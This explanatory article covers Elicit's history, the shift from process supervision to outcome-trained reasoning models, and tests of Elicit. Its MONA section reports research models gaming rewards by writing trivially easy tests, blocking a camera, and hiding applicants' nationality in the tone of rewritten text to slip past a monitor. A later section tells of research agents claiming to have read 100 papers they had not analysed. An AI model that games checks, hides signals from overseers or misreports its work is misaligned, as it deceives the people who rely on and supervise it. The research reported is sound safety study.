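Ought largely stopped operating. Its board expected minimal operations for the next few years and said the lab might resume if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. Ought's net assets fell from $5.7 million to just under $2.0 million in the year to February 2024, although it spent only about $250,000 more than it took in. ProPublica's summary doesn't account for the other $3.5 million. It also lists no income from selling assets, so it doesn't show what Elicit paid or in what form. The charity still exists on paper. Charity Navigator's *Ought Inc*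 draws on a tax form for the 2025 fiscal year and includes a mission statement that still describes Ought as building Elicit.

The founders treated the change as minor when they discussed it in April 2024. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Unbounded AI-Assisted Research with Elicit Founders Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun*, their second interview with Labenz, they spent just over two minutes on it near the end, after longer discussions of breaking down tasks and getting models to reason in writing before they answer. Byun told Latent Space that it was "really not that eventful", because the team had already been releasing something every week as a nonprofit. Elicit then had 12 people. Stuhlmüller recalled that many venture capitalists had urged them to build a legal assistant instead, because researchers have no money. He answered that research and development is a huge part of the economy,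 so helping people avoid trials that lead nowhere should be worth a lot.

### Worries about the product and the company

While Ought was still a nonprofit, Stuhlmüller accepted in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that a tool for speeding up research can also speed up AI research. He expected Elicit to reduce the risk of catastrophe overall, by supporting more and better thinking about that risk and by moving machine learning towards methods that are easier to align. He argued that if Elicit were useful enough to advance AI capabilities noticeably, it should be just as useful for safety.

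That argument is about the size of Elicit's effects and doesn't show that the benefits outweigh the harms. If Elicit becomes ten times as useful for everything, both grow tenfold, and whichever was larger stays larger. The argument also assumes that Elicit helps both kinds of research about equally. One LessWrong user wrote in 2022 that it was far more useful for general machine learning than for alignment, since it didn't seem to cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where much of the alignment work appears. The user had more or less stopped trying it for alignment. Stuhlmüller admitted that Ought wasn't supporting safety research very well yet and said it was moving in that direction. It's hard to say how much Elicit sped up AI research, and its effect may well have been tiny next to that of the large AI companies.

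Other readers worried about who would use Elicit. Stuhlmüller wanted careless people to use it because he thought they would reason better with it than without it, and he said that in a sense everyone is a less careful actor at the moment. He said Ought could monitor and restrict use to guard against people with bad intentions, and that it favoured more altruistic people when granting access. Favouring such people is harder for a company that sells to the public.

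Elicit could also help people find research that supports what they already believe. Brady distinguished people who end up with one-sided evidence by accident from those who look for it. For the first group, Elicit showed possible critiques of a paper and didn't rank papers higher for being widely cited. He conceded that Elicit might give the second group a slight advantage for a while, but thought better tools would also make misleading arguments easier to expose. Byun and Stuhlmüller warned in their OECD chapter that if language models become good at producing text before they are good at judging evidence, academics under pressure to publish may use them to turn out poor papers.

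There was little evidence that Elicit improved anyone's reasoning. In a February 2022 survey, 45% of respondents said they would be "very disappointed" to lose it, and by August users were reporting that it saved them one to two hours a week. These findings measured satisfaction and time saved, not the quality of users' reasoning. Ought said it would probably run a more formal evaluation at some point, such as a randomised trial.

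The spin-off made commercial pressure a more serious worry. Stuhlmüller had said that Ought, as a nonprofit, had "no obligation to make a commercially successful product" and would pursue one only as far as it served the mission. By 2024 Byun argued that commercial success and the mission converge, because Elicit would make money only if it helped people find the truth. She also said that the company would be choosy about how it made money, and that its legal form made this explicit.

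A member of the Elicit team developed this into a general argument in *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, a LessWrong post published after the spin-off. In this account, an alignment tax is an investment in safety that costs a company money over the next three to twelve months, and an alignment windfall is one that makes it money over the same period. Startups are under pressure to cut anything that looks inefficient, so they tend to avoid the taxes and take the windfalls. But they can only take windfalls they know about, and they rarely look far ahead or share what they find, so somebody has to discover windfalls and publicise them.

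One example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Labenz had volunteered to test an early version of GPT-4 trained only to be helpful, and he found it "totally amoral". OpenAI couldn't easily have sold that version, so making the model better behaved also made it more valuable. The post's main example was Elicit. Its customers stake their reputations on what they write, so they need accurate answers that they can check.

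This gives Elicit a good reason to care about accuracy, but a weaker reason to stay with process supervision. Elicit has a commercial reason to use process supervision only while working step by step gives the best answers, or while customers will pay extra to see the steps. If a competitor's end-to-end system became clearly more accurate, some customers would switch and Elicit would be under pressure to copy it. The founders had warned in 2022 that end-to-end training might perform better. The post's criticism that startups rarely look far ahead also applies to Elicit.

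Elicit passed $1 million in annual recurring revenue four months after launch, according to Latent Space. Customers may have been paying for the search engine or the convenient table as much as for the way Elicit reasoned. The post didn't compare Elicit with an end-to-end system, and its author still wrote that Elicit "will be" an existence proof.

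## The argument after outcome-trained models learned to reason, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and developers train it largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Byun and Stuhlmüller had hoped that supervising a system's steps could keep up with training it on results. The performance of reasoning models in mathematics and programming is evidence against that hope.

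### Training on final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its own reasoning model. The company began with a version called R1-Zero, which earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between two markers. A program compared its mathematics answers with the known ones and ran its code against a set of tests. The rewards didn't depend on the content of the reasoning.

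For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training algorithm compared each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces mistakes in attempts that still reach the correct answer.

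R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its attempts grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, so it gave R1-Zero no worked examples to imitate at this stage. The finished model, R1, had some further training and scored 79.8%. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base, scored 39.2%.

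DeepSeek also tried and abandoned a process reward model, which scores individual steps as in OpenAI's 2023 study. DeepSeek found that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, since models label them unreliably and people can't label enough of them. The model being trained also learns to exploit the reward model, which then needs resource-intensive retraining. DeepSeek cautioned that its failure didn't prove the approach can't work.

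The evidence about composition, Elicit's approach, is less direct. DeepSeek reports that taking the most common of 64 separate answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, and explains that separate attempts can't build on each other. This result doesn't rule out composition, because a program that splits up a problem does pass work from one step to the next. But a single model now did much of the planning and checking that Ought had expected to build into code.

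The founders had also predicted that optimising for results would make the intermediate work harder to understand, and R1-Zero's reasoning was indeed hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance. The more readable text was worth that small loss, though it can still misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

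The method also depends on a reliable way to check answers, which DeepSeek says is much harder to find for open-ended writing. To make R1 more helpful in general, the company used a reward model trained on preferences between answers, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. It found that more of this training could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. Elicit's founders had warned about the same problem for questions that nobody can check in time, such as thirty-year forecasts.

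Skills learned on checkable problems may still carry over to other subjects. DeepSeek was surprised that long chains of thought also improved scores on humanities and social science questions. But those were exam questions with known answers, so the scores don't show how well such a model would advise on a policy whose effects take decades to appear.

More recent work treats the choice between outcome and process rewards as a trade-off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes outcome rewards as easy to obtain wherever a checker exists, but says they don't show which step went wrong. Process rewards give more feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if developers specify them badly. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that process rewards can produce needlessly long reasoning unless something also constrains the whole answer. This could happen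 when the total reward is a sum over steps, since twenty acceptable steps can then earn more than five. *VeriGate* assumes that step-level feedback is useful and examines how to add it without losing the reliability of checking final answers.

### MONA

Scoring each step doesn't stop a system from gaming the final result, because ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set out to break that link. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, compared two training objectives. An ordinary system chooses each action to maximise

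*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the immediate reward, the later terms are future rewards, and *γ* is a discount of at most 1. Under MONA, it maximises only

*r*₁ + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out. A system can still learn long plans this way, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

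In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a small reward for valid, correct tests and a larger one for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. For example, if the task is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, a program that always returns "true" will pass ten tests whose answer is always "true". The model's measured reward was high, but its code did badly on the researchers' own tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

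A second experiment is closer to Elicit's design. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty but still scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It credited a Welsh teacher with a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the model wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA didn't do this and scored about as well as possible without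 knowing the nationality.

The penalty probably didn't cause the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model was already inclined not to mention it before training.

The loan task matters for the founders' case because it has the structure they recommended, in which the second step sees only what the first one wrote. Yet a person reading the rewritten application wouldn't have understood what it conveyed, because training had tuned both steps for the final result. The hidden signal came back even when the researchers tuned only the first step, rewarding the rewritten application according to the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. This supports the founders' insistence on building the parts separately, but it also means that a developer who tunes a single step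 for the final result could lose much of the benefit.

One drawback of MONA is that, by design, it gives up effective strategies that no overseer would approve in advance, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players. It also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just lists the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would perform optimally with ideal approval, but real overseers aren't ideal. They don't recommend it for current systems, because developers can probably still detect and fix cheating in those systems.

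In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested imperfect approval in the simplest of the original experiments, a small grid game where a system can cheat by blocking a camera. In the published results for ordinary training, the system cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model's estimates, the system in the best run still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so too little training may explain the poor performance.

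### The founders in June 2026

When Byun and Stuhlmüller returned to The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026, they were building Elicit on outcome-trained models, the kind they had warned about. Stuhlmüller joked that they had been "young and naive" when they argued for process supervision, but he thought the original problem remained.

His evidence was an informal test from two days earlier. The team asked several research agents, including Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, and then asked how many they had actually analysed. He said the typical reply was an apology and an admission that the agent hadn't done it. He attributed this to training that rewards models for their outputs, since a report that supposedly covers 100 papers looks fine to anyone who doesn't check.

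This is a plausible explanation, but the test is weak evidence for it. Stuhlmüller gave no counts and didn't say which agents failed, and his company sells one of the products. An agent might also stop early because it runs out of time or room for text. The admissions need checking too, because he said in the same interview that models are "easy to push around" and change their estimates when someone questions them. A log of the files each agent opened would show how many papers it had read.

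Stuhlmüller now considers it an open question whether to check outputs or processes. He suggested that an output could carry a "certificate" showing that the right reasoning had occurred, much as a formal proof does in mathematics. In other fields, a certificate might include citations or show how the conclusion would change with different inputs. Few people have worked on this, he said, and some answers are hard to certify. If a model reports that no paper refutes a claim, the best evidence is a record of a search that would have found one.

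Byun had changed her mind about how to inspect a process. Ought had built ICE so that developers could inspect a program's steps, but she said they learned that checking every step in order is inefficient and doesn't scale. She preferred separate checks of whether the conclusions are consistent and how much they depend on particular assumptions. Stuhlmüller still found some records of the process useful. A model's written thoughts may be untrustworthy or hidden from users, but its requests to open files are visible. If it never opened a paper's methods section, its judgment of the methods can't rest on that section.

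Elicit's main answer is a small programming language, which grew out of a rebuild that began in spring 2025. A research agent writes a workflow in this language, such as "screen all these papers, then extract data from the ones that pass", and Elicit's software runs it as written, using other models for the individual steps. Byun said the fifth paper and the 9,999th therefore go through the same process. An agent can't skip 60 papers and report them as read, though a model can still misread any one of them. Stuhlmüller thought Anthropic had recently released something similar.

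The language still builds work from smaller steps, but a model now chooses them, as Ought had always expected. Elicit's developers fixed the steps in 2022, and users chose them in Notebooks in 2024. Having a model choose the steps weakens part of the original safety argument, which relied on small models with narrow jobs, because the planner is a powerful model that another company trained largely on outcomes. Running its plan exactly as written makes the work easier to check but doesn't reveal why the model chose that plan.

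The founders are also working on what they call "world models", explicit records of what a system treats as true about a subject. Stuhlmüller had used Elicit to research a friend's cancer, and about 5,000 papers remained even after filtering. He doubted that a language model could reason coherently about all of them at once. A world model might store a biological mechanism as a diagram of causes and effects, or a company's prospects as a spreadsheet, and language models would update it as they read. People could then ask what would happen under a different treatment and get answers that agree with each other. Keeping several of these records consistent is hard, and Stuhlmüller said Elicit hadn't solved the problem.

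He also suggested why readable reasoning might remain competitive with reasoning in raw numbers. Words are discrete, so a slightly garbled word can still be recognised, and small errors don't accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. This helps preserve a message when it is copied, but it doesn't correct a clearly worded false claim.

Academics are still Elicit's largest group of users. The company also works with seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies, according to Labenz. Some of their researchers rank thousands of genes or possible drug targets, and others gather evidence to justify a drug's price to regulators and insurers. These customers have good reason to pay for a process they can audit. Byun said Elicit differs most from general chatbots in trust at large scale, and that for lighter tasks Elicit was closer to catching up with them.

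### Independent tests of Elicit

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested the systematic review feature of Elicit Pro in February and March 2025. They gave Elicit the research questions from four finished reviews. For each one, Elicit picked the 500 most relevant papers, then screened them against criteria that the researchers had adjusted to match the original review. The eligible studies in the table below include the few that only Elicit found.

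| Review | Eligible studies | Elicit included | Missed in search | Wrongly screened out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 16 | 31 | 11 |
| Physical activity | 51 | 13 | 27 | 11 |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 36 | 12 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 16 | 21 | 8 |

Elicit included 39.5% of the eligible studies on average, while the traditional searches found 94.5%. Most of its misses happened during the search, although 76 of the 91 papers the search failed to find were in Semantic Scholar, the database it used. Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed, so it was useful as a supplement.

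Lau and Golder also praise Elicit's precision, because 41.8% of the papers it accepted were eligible, compared with 7.55% for the traditional searches. The comparison favors Elicit because its figure was calculated after screening and the traditional one before. Before screening, only about 6% of the papers in Elicit's initial lists of 500 were eligible.

In the screening test, Elicit accepted nine papers published before 2015 even though the criteria excluded them. It also scored two copies of the same paper differently, accepting one and rejecting the other. The test predates the new programming language, but running a step on every paper wouldn't prevent errors like these.

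Elicit has done better at extracting data from papers that researchers supply. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) gave 30 articles to Elicit's high-accuracy mode and to ChatGPT running GPT-4o in July 2024. They used the same prompts for both and compared the results with data that two people had extracted independently. Elicit found 92% of the relevant data and ChatGPT 89%, a difference that could easily be chance. Elicit gave fabricated or otherwise incorrect data in four of its 90 extractions, and ChatGPT in three. Elicit scored 77% and ChatGPT 80% on the measurements specific to each review, which were the hardest. The study found no clear benefit from using Elicit over a general chatbot, though it was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either tool.

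Results depend heavily on what counts as a good extraction. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025) compared Elicit's extractions from 20 randomised trials in August and September 2024 with summaries on a nursing research website. Only 4.3% of Elicit's answers contradicted the human ones, but 45.7% left out something important. For treatment effects, which readers of a trial usually care about most, 19 of the 20 answers were incomplete. In 29.3% of cases, Elicit gave correct information that the human summaries lacked.

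A test on glaucoma reviews was less favourable. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* (2025) rated 51.4% of Elicit's 1,274 answers accurate and 12.5% wrong, and most of the others were missing. ChatPDF, which answers questions about uploaded documents, was accurate more often (60.3%) but also wrong slightly more often.

Elicit reports much better figures for its current product. It says its abstract screening keeps 97% of relevant papers and rejects 93% of irrelevant ones, up from 93.6% and 62.8% in an earlier evaluation. Elicit ran both tests itself, and they measured only screening, whereas most of the missed papers that Lau and Golder found were lost in the search.

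At least one published review, *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages* (2026), used the newer version. In July 2026 Elicit ranked 5,000 records for the review's section on young people and put forward 20 for full-text screening, but it couldn't get the full text of ten of those. A reviewer judged six of the ten potentially relevant and retrieved them, but none met all the criteria for direct evidence. The review wasn't designed to measure how many relevant papers Elicit had missed.
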